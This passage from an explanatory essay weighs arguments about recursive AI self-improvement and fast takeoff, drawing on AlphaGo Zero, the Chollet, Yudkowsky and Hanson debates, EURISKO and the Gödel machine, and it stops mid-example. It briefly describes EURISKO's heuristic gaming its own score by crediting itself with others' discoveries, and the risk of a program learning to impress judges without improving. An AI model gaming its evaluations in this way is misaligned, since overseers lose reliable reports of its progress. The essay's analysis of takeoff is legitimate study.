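4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities get closer to the results of the search, and its predictions of the winner get closer to what happened.

A better network makes the search stronger, the stronger search produces better games, and training on those games improves the network again. To guard against changes that only looked like improvements, the researchers tested each new network against the current best one over 400 games. They used the new network to generate further games only if it won more than 55%.

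AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours it beat that version 100–0, running on four specialised chips to its opponent's 48. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days. This network won 89 out of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a program that had first learned from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

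After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played greedily to capture stones, much as a human beginner does. By 19 hours it was playing for influence and territory. It rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer some variations that nobody had known. Its learning differed from a human's in order as well as speed. Ladders, long capturing sequences that may run across the whole board, are among the first things people learn about Go, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training.

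Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. This network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program beat it within a day of training. So human expertise gave a Go program a useful head start, but imitating it closely did not produce the best play.

This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that a single learner can't outdo what a civilisation has accumulated. In the interview, Chollet allows that very fast growth in ability is probably possible "to some extent" within a specific area. Yudkowsky wants to go much further. He sees no sharp distinction between learning Go and learning to reason, since in his view a general reasoner just learns a broader class of problems. If AlphaGo Zero could pass all human knowledge of Go, he asks, why couldn't an "AGI Zero" pass the human understanding of how to do science?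 (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a human's.)

One important difference between Go and science, however, is that practice in science takes more time and equipment. The rules of Go are all a computer needs to simulate the game perfectly, so the program could finish about 19 games a second. A laboratory running one experiment a day would need more than 13,000 years to run as many experiments as the program played games. It could run many at once, but each would still need equipment, and researchers often have to see one result before they know what to try next.

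A game of Go also has a definite winner. Human scoring isn't well defined if a game ends before the players have settled the boundaries of their territory, so the researchers trained the program with a scoring rule that a computer can always apply. Nobody has a comparable rule for the value of a scientific idea. Experts may disagree about it for decades, and a program that learned from their approval might get better at impressing them without getting better at science.

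The game of Go stays the same however well anyone plays it. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, scientists have to decide what to work on, and sometimes invent the concepts that make a question worth asking.

Silver and colleagues say that their approach is "most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information", in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both can see everything. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that the method, extended to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, reached a superhuman level within 24 hours. The method therefore works beyond Go, but chess and shogi also have exact rules and definite results. In *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), Silver and Hassabis hoped to apply similar techniques to "structured problems" such as protein folding and the search for new materials.

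Parts of AI research also have this structure. Anthropic's test of speeding up a training program is one example, because a computer can measure success quickly and exactly. For such work, AlphaGo Zero is a reasonable precedent for a machine quickly overtaking human experts. It is a much weaker precedent for choosing a research direction or judging whether a new model really is more intelligent.

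The comparison has another limit, which would remain even if research were exactly like Go. AlphaGo Zero started with no expertise in Go, but its designers gave it a way of learning. They took the form of its neural network from work on image recognition, chose the search method, and tuned the search settings using an earlier run. The network improved for three days while the learning algorithm stayed the same. The program surpassed what civilisation knew about playing Go, but it didn't add to what civilisation knew about building programs that learn Go, as recursive self-improvement would require. Yudkowsky accepts that nothing he would "remotely consider" a seed AI was involved, and uses the case to show how fast a machine's abilities can grow.

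### Are brains or tools the bottleneck?

Chollet says people externalise their thinking whenever they write notes or a computer program. Large problems are too much for one brain, so civilisation handles them with a network of brains together with books, computers and institutions. The experiments on culture support much of this. But Chollet also infers that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI, and that better brains would make no qualitative difference.

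If tools and brains work together, improving either can help, even when most of the knowledge is in the tools. A library contains far more than any of its readers know, but how much they learn from it still depends on how fast they read and how well they understand.

Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster, but who have ordinary computers and no new physical experiments. He guesses that progress might become 50 times faster. He can't believe that it wouldn't speed up at all, and it's hard to disagree with him on that.

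The figure of 50 is more doubtful. If the researchers kept working in the same way, they could get a fifty-fold gain only if everything except thinking originally took up at most about 2% of their time. If they spent half their time waiting for computers to finish, they would gain less than a factor of two. But Yudkowsky expects them to change how they work, by running smaller experiments that finish sooner, so the true figure depends on how well careful thought can replace large experiments. On this account, the bottlenecks Chollet describes are real, but they include human brains.

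The boundary between brain and tool may also matter less for software. Every child has to learn what its parents already knew, and scientists spend a growing part of their careers catching up with their field. A program could copy knowledge directly and use its tools through a much faster connection than eyes and fingers. Chollet's premise describes how human ability works now, but the fact that humans rely on external tools doesn't show whether an AI would face the same delays.

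### Is civilisation's progress linear?

Chollet's main example of recursive self-improvement is science. Scientific discoveries lead to better computers and instruments, which help scientists make further discoveries. In the Lex Fridman interview, he calls science "probably the closest thing we have today" to a superhuman AI that improves itself. Yet he thinks science uses exponentially growing resources to produce only linear progress.

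Chollet cites work by Michael Nielsen as evidence. As Chollet describes it, Nielsen asked experts to rate the significance of major discoveries from the past 100 to 150 years. The amount of significant discovery per year stayed roughly constant in every field, so the total grew linearly. The number of scientists grew enormously over the same period, so each of them seems to be contributing less.

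Chollet attributes this to "exponential friction". Early researchers in a field make the easy discoveries. Their successors have more to learn before they can contribute, more colleagues to keep up with, and more expensive experiments to run. He compares science to a device that accelerates in proportion to its own acceleration. In theory its speed grows without limit, but on Earth air resistance would hold it to a top speed. Without air, something else would eventually limit it, such as the speed of light.

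Expert ratings are a rough measure of progress, since judges may compare a discovery with others of its own time and miss an overall rise. Chollet also suggests that investment in science adjusts to keep progress linear, because the scientific community expects it to be. If he's right, progress is linear partly because of how much effort people choose to make, and more effort might make it accelerate.

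Yudkowsky's main reply cites world GDP, the total value of what the world's economies produce. Chollet had written that no complex real-world system follows the equation X(t + 1) = X(t) × a, where a is greater than 1. This equation describes exponential growth, in which a quantity increases by the same percentage in each period. World GDP has grown roughly this way for a long time, so Chollet's general claim is false.

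But exponential growth in GDP is compatible with linear growth in science. Suppose that scientists make ten important discoveries every year, and that each one makes the economy 0.3% more productive. The total number of discoveries rises linearly, while output grows by about 3% a year. GDP also grows when more people work, so some of its growth comes from additional inputs rather than improvement. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear. He blames human bureaucracies and doesn't expect a single unified AI to have the same trouble, though he gives little evidence for either claim in this reply.

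Barak rejects the linear claim more directly. He says that scientific progress has been accelerating because scientists use its results to make more progress, as when quantum physics helps engineers build new computers. He doesn't give measurements, but his position shows that someone can agree with Chollet that civilisation is what improves itself and still expect that improvement to speed up.

Exponential growth isn't an explosion either, at least in the mathematical sense of becoming infinite in a finite time. Growth can even be faster than exponential without exploding in this sense, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out. Vinding (2020) argues in *When Machines Improve Machines* that asking whether intelligence can explode basically amounts to asking whether the economy can. He doesn't dismiss the possibility, because the growth rate of the world economy has jumped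 in the past, but he thinks recent trends in economic growth and computer hardware give some reason for doubt. GDP growth is a counterexample to Chollet's claim that such systems can't grow exponentially, but it doesn't show that any system will grow faster than that.

Economic history is more useful as evidence about bottlenecks. Yudkowsky notes that growth didn't end in the year 1200 for lack of wheat. When a necessary input falls behind, people try to produce more of it or find a way to do without it, and they have often succeeded. So a bottleneck won't necessarily stop a process. But whole societies found those solutions, often over generations. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI able to design its own biological machinery might hardly need the human economy, but this assumes the AI has already got past most of its bottlenecks.

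He also accuses Chollet of a fallacy that he calls "precedented, therefore harmless". His example is someone who isn't worried about a supernova because society already copes with thermonuclear weapons, which also release enormous heat by fusing light elements. The two belong on the same scale, but the same precautions won't necessarily work for both. Likewise, a civilisation and a self-improving program might both contain feedback loops but run at completely different speeds. The chain reaction in a nuclear bomb, for example, is a feedback loop that ends long before anyone can respond.

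The accusation is fair where Chollet argues that better brains will make no qualitative difference because the loop has already run for a long time. But he can also use past cases to make a more modest argument. If most feedback loops we know of have slowed down, that's some reason to expect the next one to slow down too, unless it differs in a relevant way. Chollet says in the interview that his view of science as a good model for a self-improving AI is an intuition, and that he isn't trying to prove anything.

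So Yudkowsky needs to explain why AI would be an exception. He suggests that it could be one because machines can run faster than neurons, copy their knowledge, and connect directly to their tools. These are good reasons to think that a software loop could run much faster than civilisation's, but not that each round would be easier than the last, which an explosion would require.

### Could machines have a culture of their own?

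The philosopher Neil Levy reached a conclusion similar to Chollet's with a different argument. In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* (2016), he argues that people overestimate what a highly intelligent machine could do because they overestimate what intelligence has done for humans. He calls this the "Martian" intuition, after the film *The Martian*, whose stranded hero survives by applying science to one problem after another. Levy thinks real people in unfamiliar places are more likely to die.

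In 1846, two British ships under Sir John Franklin became stuck in the ice at King William Island in the Arctic. The crews were experienced and well equipped, and the local Netsilik Inuit considered the island rich in resources, but every man died. About half a century later, Roald Amundsen spent two winters there and survived, because the Netsilik taught him how. Surviving there takes layered boots, clothes that hold heat while letting moisture out, and snow houses that stay above 10°C inside without melting. Levy argues that no individual, however intelligent, could invent all of this.

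Copying only part of a tradition can be dangerous too. The explorers Burke and Wills, crossing Australia in 1861, saw Aboriginal people make cakes from the seeds of the nardoo plant and tried to do the same. They skipped roasting the seed cases before grinding them. The cakes satisfied their hunger but deprived them of vitamin B, which probably hastened their deaths.

These cases show that intelligence can't quickly replace inherited knowledge when mistakes are slow, expensive or fatal. AlphaGo Zero could lose millions of games and use up only computing time, whereas Franklin's men couldn't repeatedly practise surviving an Arctic winter. So a lack of culture is a severe handicap with some problems and a minor one with others, even for an isolated machine.

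Levy considers the possibility that culture mainly compensates for weaknesses that a machine wouldn't have. For example, people tend to look for evidence that supports their own theories, and a scientific community corrects this because rivals look for the flaws. A machine might not have this bias. Levy replies that the bias could be useful in a group, since people who stubbornly defend their views may explore more of the alternatives than impartial people. He also doubts that more processing power would remove the need for mental shortcuts. Even choosing where to eat dinner could involve unlimited considerations, and something has to determine which to ignore.

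A machine might also read everything humans have written and combine that knowledge with its own greater intelligence. Levy thinks this would give it a lasting advantage only if the world stopped changing. Otherwise the knowledge would become less useful, and the machine would need a culture that kept developing.

But Levy says that if a machine can have intelligence, it can also have culture, and it might even design better ways of accumulating knowledge than people have. He calls the result a "cultural ratchet", in which each generation of AIs inherits a better culture and uses it to produce the next. His argument therefore counts against recursive self-improvement by a single AI that relies only on processing power, but leaves open the possibility that a population of AIs could improve itself this way.

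Levy also remains optimistic because groups think better when their members disagree. AIs would benefit from humans' different ideas, so they'd have a reason to keep us alive and flourishing, and we could adopt many of their innovations. Levy admits that this argument isn't decisive, because machines might be able to simulate the diversity they need. They could also get it from one another if their designers gave them different training or goals. A group of programs that criticised each other's work and kept the best results would have what Levy considers essential to human success, even without any humans in it.

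## Why do others deny that civilisation is recursive at all?

Levy's cultural ratchet could keep working even if no program in it ever became a better learner. Human culture has grown in much the same way, and some people think this is why civilisation doesn't improve itself recursively. On this view, its discoveries never improve the brains that make them.

Yudkowsky defended this position in an online debate with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008. MIRI later published their posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for one AI becoming vastly more capable than everything around it within weeks or hours. Yudkowsky complained that whenever he described this, people told him that humanity was already doing it.

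He answered by sorting the causes of any achievement, such as a bridge, into five levels:

1. The object level is the particular problem, in this case building the bridge.
2. Knowledge includes facts that help to solve it, such as how gravity works.
3. Metaknowledge is knowledge about how to find things out, such as science and mathematics.
4. The cognitive level consists of the brain's own algorithms, which people mostly can't observe in themselves.
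5. The metacognitive level is whatever designed those algorithms. For humans, this was natural selection.

The first three levels feed back into one another. For example, better instruments improve science, which in turn leads to better instruments. But inventing an instrument doesn't rewrite the brain's algorithms.

Yudkowsky contrasts this with an AI given the ordinary programming task of writing a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI itself uses the old algorithm, it can install the new one and start its next task with a better memory. Its ordinary work has then changed the underlying design of its mind, which only natural selection has done in humans.

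One commenter objected that brains do change, since blind people who read braille devote more of the brain to their fingers. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the brain's algorithms for rewiring are constant, not the wiring itself. He could say the same about a child who learns to count, because the child thinks differently afterwards but the way children learn is unchanged. The commenter was not satisfied, because nobody knows how deep the brain's ability to adapt goes. That's a reasonable worry about the exact boundary between wiring and algorithms, though it would be surprising if learning braille or arithmetic changed the basic mechanism of learning very much.

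### Four sources of sudden progress

If civilisation isn't recursive, something else must explain why its progress has sometimes sped up so much. Yudkowsky proposed several mechanisms, beginning in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008).

A cascade, in which one development makes a different one possible, could speed up history without improving anyone's brain. Farming kept people in one place, which led to regular trade, then to records of debts, and so to writing. Farming also produced surpluses that supported cities and specialists. Yudkowsky suspects that one person who thinks about a subject all her life contributes more to it than a hundred farmers who occasionally wonder about it.

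A cycle is more regular, because the output of a process becomes its input and the process repeats. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The important number is k, the average number of further splits each split causes.

Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. With the 57th in place, his team withdrew a neutron-absorbing control rod in small steps. After each step the radiation rose and then levelled off, until the last step brought k to 1.0006 and the radiation began doubling every two minutes. At 0.9994 it would have levelled off again, so a tiny change in k determined whether the reaction kept growing.

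An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier, as calculus did for physics. Insights can lead to further insights, but they don't form a cycle, since Newton couldn't repeat his work and get a calculus twice as powerful. Evolution has occasionally produced something similar. The ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, could make a far wider range of proteins than it was making when it first evolved.

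The fourth mechanism, recursion, occurs when an AI redesigns its own cognitive algorithms. Yudkowsky thinks civilisation has had plenty of cascades, cycles and insights, but no recursion.

He borrows k as a rough measure of how many further improvements each improvement leads to. The comparison is inexact, as he says, because uranium atoms all split in much the same way, while a programmer can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. The easy improvements to a program may run out, so an AI's k could start above 1 and later fall below it.

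### Why Engelbart's tools fell short

Hanson tested these ideas on an imaginary company, UberTool. It develops tools that help to improve one another, keeps the best versions for itself, and continues until it can take over most industries. Hanson thought that bursts of mutual improvement among tools were common but usually ran out quickly, and that no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

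The work of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, was the closest thing to a real UberTool. In 1962 he proposed using computers to make people better at solving problems, including the problem of building better computer tools. Six years later, his team showed a thousand computer professionals a working system with a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. His aim was almost exactly recursive self-improvement, and in 2003 he titled a paper *Improving Our Ability to Improve*.

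Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. In *Friendly Teams* (2008), Hanson observed that the team's tools did not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving tools. He thought Engelbart already had the key ideas, and that a demonstration of modern software wouldn't have helped him much. Useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

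Yudkowsky argued that tools such as Engelbart's mouse did little to speed up further invention because they didn't improve the brain. Cutting and pasting text is much easier than retyping it, but most of the work of writing is thinking of good sentences and arguments. If Engelbart overestimated typing's share of the work by a factor of ten, an expected improvement of 20% would turn out to be 2%. Only improvements that help to produce further improvements matter for a feedback loop, and a mouse does little to help the brain think of new tools. The result might have been different if using the mouse had also made Engelbart more intelligent.

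The team also depended on the outside world. If it produced only 1% of the progress it used, with the rest coming from sources such as chip makers and other programmers, a 50% improvement in its own productivity would speed up its overall progress by only 0.5%. Even inside the team, a 50% boost might lead to another of 10% and then one of 1%, making it about 67% more productive in total. That is useful, but not enough to overtake a world with a thousand times as many people.

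These figures are only illustrations, and neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had measurements. Hanson found some of Yudkowsky's guesses hard to believe. He asked whether an office worker with modern computers was really only 10% more productive than one in 1950, even at making better computer tools.

Their explanations are compatible, since in both, Engelbart's tools couldn't help with most of the work. They disagree about what this implies for AI. Yudkowsky thinks an AI could take over the intellectual work that Engelbart had to leave to other people, and then improve how it did that work. Hanson asks why a small team of AI minds should succeed where a small team with excellent tools did not. He later compared minds to cities. New York works well because a great many details are right, and nobody understands them all, so he doesn't expect a brilliant theory to produce a vastly better city at once.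 He expects minds to improve gradually for the same reason.

### Sustained strong recursion

Engelbart did use better tools to make better tools, but Yudkowsky distinguishes this from "sustained strong recursion". In the book's chapter on that idea, he imagines a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends it all. The friend buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and says that his earnings are now increasing his earnings. He is right, but the increase happens only once. He will get $100,500 every year from then on, so his cumulative earnings will still grow in a straight line.

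If an investor had $100,000 in bonds paying 5% and reinvested 80% of the interest, the investment would grow by 4% a year. It would grow exponentially, reaching about $100,000 × e^(0.04t) after t years. The feedback is sustained because every gain leads to another.

Feedback can also be sustained but weak. Yudkowsky tests its strength by imagining that the friend receives an extra $10,000. If the friend always buys exactly $100 of bonds a year, the money has no lasting effect on how fast he earns. If he invests half of any money he finds, the effect is considerable.

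Yudkowsky then applied this test to chip design. Many people had told him that computer chips already improve themselves, because engineers use computers to design the next generation. At the time, computing power was doubling roughly every 18 months, a trend known as Moore's law. He asked what would happen if Intel's engineers could use only computers from 1998, or if they received sealed computers from 2018. He guessed that the doubling time would change by about a month in either direction, which would make the feedback very weak.

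A reader who had worked at Intel disagreed with Yudkowsky's estimate of one month. Engineers there relied heavily on simulating their chips, so with computers from ten years in the future they could complete a design cycle hundreds of times faster. But the number of transistors on a chip depends on the manufacturing process. Developing that process takes physical experiments, and faster computers would not speed up many of them. Yudkowsky said he hadn't realised how much Intel depended on simulation. His estimate therefore has little support, though manufacturing might still have kept the overall effect small.

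Tim Tyler, another commenter, thought Yudkowsky was measuring the wrong loop. Intel's chips also go to people who write software and design monitors, and Intel's engineers use the results. Taking modern computers away only from Intel would leave most of that loop in place. A proper test would have to give everyone computers from 1998, and the effect would presumably be larger.

For a clear case of strong feedback, Yudkowsky imagined that the engineers themselves were software running on the chips they designed. Let R(y) be the speed of the chips after y years of research, as the engineers experience time. For human engineers, those years are the same as calendar years. Engineers who run on the chips get through research faster as the chips improve, so

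dy/dt = R(y),

where t is calendar time. If R(y) is exponential, say e^y, the solution is y = −ln(C − t), where C is a constant, and y becomes infinite when t reaches C. This is an explosion in the mathematical sense, because each doubling of the chips' speed takes half as long as the one before.

The loop easily passes Yudkowsky's test. After six doublings, the chips would make the engineers work 64 times faster. If the engineers then got stuck for ten years of their own time, the delay would last about eight weeks for everyone else. Yudkowsky had to assume that their robots and sensors sped up at the same rate, because otherwise the engineers would spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

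### Flatline or take off

Yudkowsky expected progress in a self-improving process either to nearly stop, because each improvement leads to too few others, or to quickly become far too fast for people to follow, because improvements multiply. He thought steady progress at a human pace would need "exactly the right law of diminishing returns".

Yudkowsky reasoned from two periods of history. While natural selection was improving brains, ability rose at a steady or slightly increasing rate. Once brains had stopped changing much, people used them to accumulate knowledge, and progress became exponential or slightly faster. An AI that redesigned itself would combine the two processes, because the knowledge it accumulated would improve the mind that was accumulating it. Yudkowsky found it hard to see how the resulting rate of progress could happen to match the pace of human affairs. He accepted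 that it might be close to zero, as when EURISKO, a 1980s program that could revise its own rules, ran out of improvements.

He argues that good mind designs don't get rapidly harder to find, since evolution didn't slow down as it approached humans. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, so they don't need a hundred times the computing power.

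The mathematics doesn't force a choice between stopping and exploding, however. Suppose that a system's rate of improvement depends on its current ability y according to

dy/dt = y^p,

where p measures how well ability translates into further improvement. If p is more than 1, ability becomes infinite in a finite time. If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If p is between 0 and 1, ability keeps growing without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When p is ½, for instance, ability eventually grows with the square of time. This is neither a flatline nor an explosion, and it doesn't need a finely tuned value of p.

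Yudkowsky used equations like these as illustrations and did not think they could describe a real AI. He could also reply that speed matters as well as the shape of the curve. If a machine did a year's thinking in an hour, its progress might look explosive to us even if each doubling took it longer than the last. That is a good reason to doubt that a self-improving AI would keep to a human pace, but only if most of the time goes into thinking.

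The commenter Phil Goetz considered the claim the most important and controversial part of the argument, and asked for equations with specific numbers. He thought it ignored forces that slow progress, such as research needing ever more resources, which Chollet later called exponential friction. An AI trying to improve itself might face the same problem. Yudkowsky blamed bureaucracy for the slowdown, as he later did in his reply to Chollet, but research on a single problem could get harder even for a perfectly organised researcher.

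Goetz also doubted the evidence from evolution. He suggested that conditions may have happened to favour intelligence for a while, and that we notice its rapid rise only because it produced us. Another commenter replied that if such luck were needed, we should expect it to be spread over the whole history of life instead of concentrated in the last few million years.

Even if the evolutionary record is representative, it shows only how well a blind search did up to the human level. Yudkowsky admitted that intelligent designers might meet diminishing returns where evolution hadn't, but he regarded this as a small loophole. It seems larger, because a designer who understands her work may find the easy improvements early and be left with the hard ones, and nobody in 2008 had any data on minds above the human level. He also conceded in a postscript that exponential growth is clearer for what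 humans produce than for what they know.

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the research group AI Impacts reviewed arguments for a related claim, that AI progress will suddenly jump far ahead of its past trend. None convinced the group that a large jump is more likely for AI than for any other technology, though it considers the question open. Self-improvement could be rapid without such a jump, since a smooth curve can also become very steep.

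### Which part has to change?

Tyler thought that intelligence had been improving itself for millions of years, because animals use their brains to choose mates and their choices affect the next generation's brains. Yudkowsky considered this silly. A prehistoric woman didn't choose a man because she foresaw that a slight mutation in his visual cortex would make other useful mutations possible. Mate choice makes some traits more common, but evolution still finds improvements without foresight, and the preferred traits may have nothing to do with intelligence.

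He was right that choosing a mate isn't designing a brain, but Tyler had claimed only that brains influence later brains, which is true if mate choice favoured intelligence. Tyler said that evolution had so far involved intelligent selection, and that intelligent design would be new.

He made a similar argument about culture. People don't think with their brains alone, so he proposed treating a person and her machines as a single system. Someone taking an IQ test could photograph the questions, send them to people paid to solve them, and get a very high score. If the system includes her phone and the people she pays, its abilities have improved enormously over the past century. Yudkowsky would say that her brain is no better at solving the questions than it was before.

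Tyler and Yudkowsky agreed about much of what had happened. Tyler accepted that the genetics of the human brain had hardly changed, and he expected a dramatic change once humans dropped out of the loop. Yudkowsky accepted that knowledge had produced more knowledge with k above 1, and even that humanity was in a foom relative to the rest of the biosphere. They disputed whether improvement counts as recursive when it changes everything except the brain.

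Hanson asked why Yudkowsky reserved the word "recursive" for changes to mental architecture, when many earlier inventions had also let people deliberately improve things they couldn't before. If "recursive" means that growth accelerates, Hanson argued, we don't yet know whether a self-improving AI would be recursive. If it means that several causes of growth encourage one another, civilisation qualifies, but such loops don't always make growth accelerate. Yudkowsky answered that he was comparing a system whose output feeds back into the process that produces it with the same system without that feedback. He also thought that inventing farming and rewriting one's own source code deserved separate words, at least until someone had shown that they behave alike.

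That's a sensible reason for a distinction, but Yudkowsky's examples involve two different tests, whether an improvement reaches the mind that produces it and how strongly it feeds back. When a commenter asked about people who edit the genes that build their brains, he said the returns would be slow, partly because each generation takes about 18 years to grow up. He thought raising the average IQ to 140 would have huge effects on society but still wouldn't be the kind of loop he meant, even though it would change the brain itself. In the reverse case, the engineers who run on their own chips get extremely strong feedback but only think faster, with minds of the same design. A program that rewrote its own memory algorithm, gained 1% and never found another improvement would pass the first test and fail the second.

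## What happens when a program is applied to its own code?

A compiler is a program that translates source code, the text that programmers write, into instructions a computer can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so that it can compile itself. This is called bootstrapping, and it's a simple case of a program benefiting from an improvement it produces, but the improvement doesn't lead to further ones.

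Suppose that an old compiler translates programs correctly but does nothing to make them fast. A programmer writes the source code for a new compiler, which includes routines for producing faster programs, and then builds it three times. The run times here are invented:

| Version of the new compiler | Compiled by | Time it takes to compile its own source | Programs it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
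| First build | Old compiler | 100 seconds | Fast |
| Second build | First build | 60 seconds | Fast |
| Third build | Second build | 60 seconds | Fast |

The first build contains the new routines because they are in the source code, but it runs slowly because the old compiler translated it. When the first build compiles its own source, it applies the routines to themselves, and the second build compiles the same source in 60 seconds.

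The second build then applies the same routines to the same text, so the third build is an exact copy of the second, as is every later one. The process has reached a fixed point, a state that further builds don't change. Compiler developers use this as a test, because a difference between the second and third builds usually means something has gone wrong. The standard build of GCC, a widely used free compiler, includes this comparison.

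Only the compiler's speed has improved. The first and second builds follow the same source code, so a game will run exactly as fast whichever build compiles it. To get faster games, someone has to write a better optimising routine, because compiling the compiler with itself doesn't produce one.

In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) describes a related case in which an optimiser repeatedly rewrites its own source code. He suggests that the first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, with no gain after a few more. These figures are also illustrations. Later passes can find new improvements because one simplification may expose another. But the optimiser can detect only certain kinds of inefficiency, and eventually none of those are left.

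Extra speed could lead to better output if the compiler worked to a time limit. It might spend an hour trying different arrangements of its instructions and keep the fastest. A faster version could try more arrangements in the next hour, and might find one that made it faster still. However, if trying twice as many arrangements made it only 5% faster, the next round could try only 5% more, and the loop would soon stall.

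### EURISKO

EURISKO could change its rules for finding improvements, which a compiler can't do. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed it around 1980 as a successor to AM, his program for exploring elementary mathematics. AM relied on heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking at extreme cases of an interesting concept. It rediscovered ideas such as prime numbers but later found little of interest, and Lenat suspected that its fixed heuristics didn't suit the new concepts it had reached. In EURISKO, he represented heuristics the same way as the concepts they worked on, so one heuristic could modify another or itself.

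EURISKO's best-known success was in a tournament for the game *Traveller*, in which players design a fleet of spaceships within a fixed budget. The program simulated battles between possible designs. The resulting fleet consisted mostly of slow, heavily armoured ships. Lenat entered it in the 1981 national championship and won. He won again in 1982 with a new fleet, after the organisers changed the rules.

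But Lenat regularly went through the program's results, threw out bad ideas and encouraged good ones. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the victory and EURISKO 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. The victories show that the pair were good at designing fleets, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the program was getting better at improving its heuristics, or how it would have done without him.

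EURISKO also did not measure its own progress reliably. It scored each heuristic's worth based partly on what the heuristic had helped to discover. One heuristic got nearly the highest possible score by adding its name to the lists of creators of other valuable discoveries.

There are several explanations for why EURISKO stalled. In 1984, Lenat and John Seely Brown attributed much of AM's success to the programming language Lisp. AM's mathematical concepts were short Lisp programs, and a small change to one often produced another meaningful concept. Heuristics required longer programs, and a small change would usually break them. EURISKO split its heuristics into many small parts to make useful changes more likely, but a person still had to choose a suitable way to represent each subject.

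Lenat also came to think that such programs knew too little about the world. From 1984 he worked on Cyc, an attempt to write down an enormous amount of common-sense knowledge by hand. Yudkowsky's explanation is that each improvement led to too few others. This is compatible with the other two explanations, since a poor representation or a lack of knowledge could be why so few improvements followed. If Lenat's later view is right, EURISKO needed a large body of inherited knowledge, like the one children get from human culture. To find out how much the self-modification helped, researchers would have to compare EURISKO with a copy whose heuristics stayed fixed, and give both the same amount of human guidance.

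### The Gödel machine

A program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help should avoid EURISKO's mistakes about its own progress. This is the idea behind the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a mathematical system can make statements about itself. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the machine works as follows:

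1. It starts with an ordinary program for solving problems and a second program, the proof searcher.
2. A utility function measures how well the machine can expect to do. It is the expected total of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life.
3. A set of axioms describes the hardware, the rewards, the environment, and the machine's initial state, including its own code.
4. The proof searcher looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now has higher utility than continuing without it.
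5. If a checking routine confirms the proof in time, the machine makes the rewrite. It may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

The comparison in step 4 is demanding because the proof has to show that switching now is better than continuing to search, which might find a better rewrite later. According to Schmidhuber's theorem, every rewrite the machine makes is optimal in this sense, provided that the axioms are consistent and can express the utility function. The utility function covers the machine's whole future, so the proof also covers how a rewrite affects later rewrites. A change that sped up the problem solver but damaged the proof searcher could count as a loss.

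Suppose a Gödel machine earns a point for each puzzle it solves, and a new sorting routine would save two milliseconds per puzzle but take a second to install. The time saved would exceed the installation time after 500 puzzles. A programmer who expected thousands of puzzles would test the routine and install it. The Gödel machine would need axioms that let it calculate how many puzzles to expect and how long each instruction takes. It would also have to prove that the routine doesn't introduce errors that would lower its score. Ten thousand successful trials wouldn't be enough by themselves, though they could contribute to a proof if the axioms included suitable rules for learning from evidence.

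The proof is also only as reliable as its axioms. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) distinguishes between a program that checks proofs correctly and a theory that proves only true statements. A perfect checker can therefore approve a proof of something false. Consistent axioms don't prevent this, because they can still describe the environment wrongly. The machine might then prove that a harmful rewrite was the best one available.

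Finding a proof is also hard. Yampolskiy groups the Gödel machine with brute-force searches through possible programs, and he considers such searches infeasible in practice. A 100-bit string is about as long as a dozen characters of text, but a computer testing a billion such strings a second would take about 40 trillion years to try all 2^100 of them. A proof searcher can try short proofs first, but a useful proof about a large program is unlikely to be short.

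Löb's theorem also limits how a machine can justify trusting its successor. It implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind can't prove that everything it proves is true. So a machine can't guarantee its successor's reasoning in general by arguing that the successor will make only changes it can prove to be good, and that whatever it proves is true. The machine may still be able to verify a specific change, such as a faster routine that always gives the same answers.

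Despite these difficulties, the Gödel machine clearly shows what it would mean for a program to improve its own improver. The machine can rewrite its own proof searcher, so the idea makes sense for a single program as well as for civilisations. But Schmidhuber's theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a useful rewrite, let alone achieve sustained strong recursion. If it never finds a proof, it will keep running its original software. Later systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine test their changes instead of proving that they will help.

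### Can a program recognise an improvement?

Any self-improving program needs a way to decide which changes to keep. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) calls this a gate and proves that no gate can be right about every possible change.

In the simplest case, a program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0. Otherwise it scores 0. The gate takes the current program and a proposed replacement as input, and must always either accept or reject the replacement. A perfect gate would accept every replacement that scores higher than the current program and reject all others.

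Now suppose that the current program scores 0, and that the proposed replacement works like this:

- It runs the gate to find out whether the gate would accept it.
- If the gate would accept it, it outputs 0.
- If the gate would reject it, it outputs 1.

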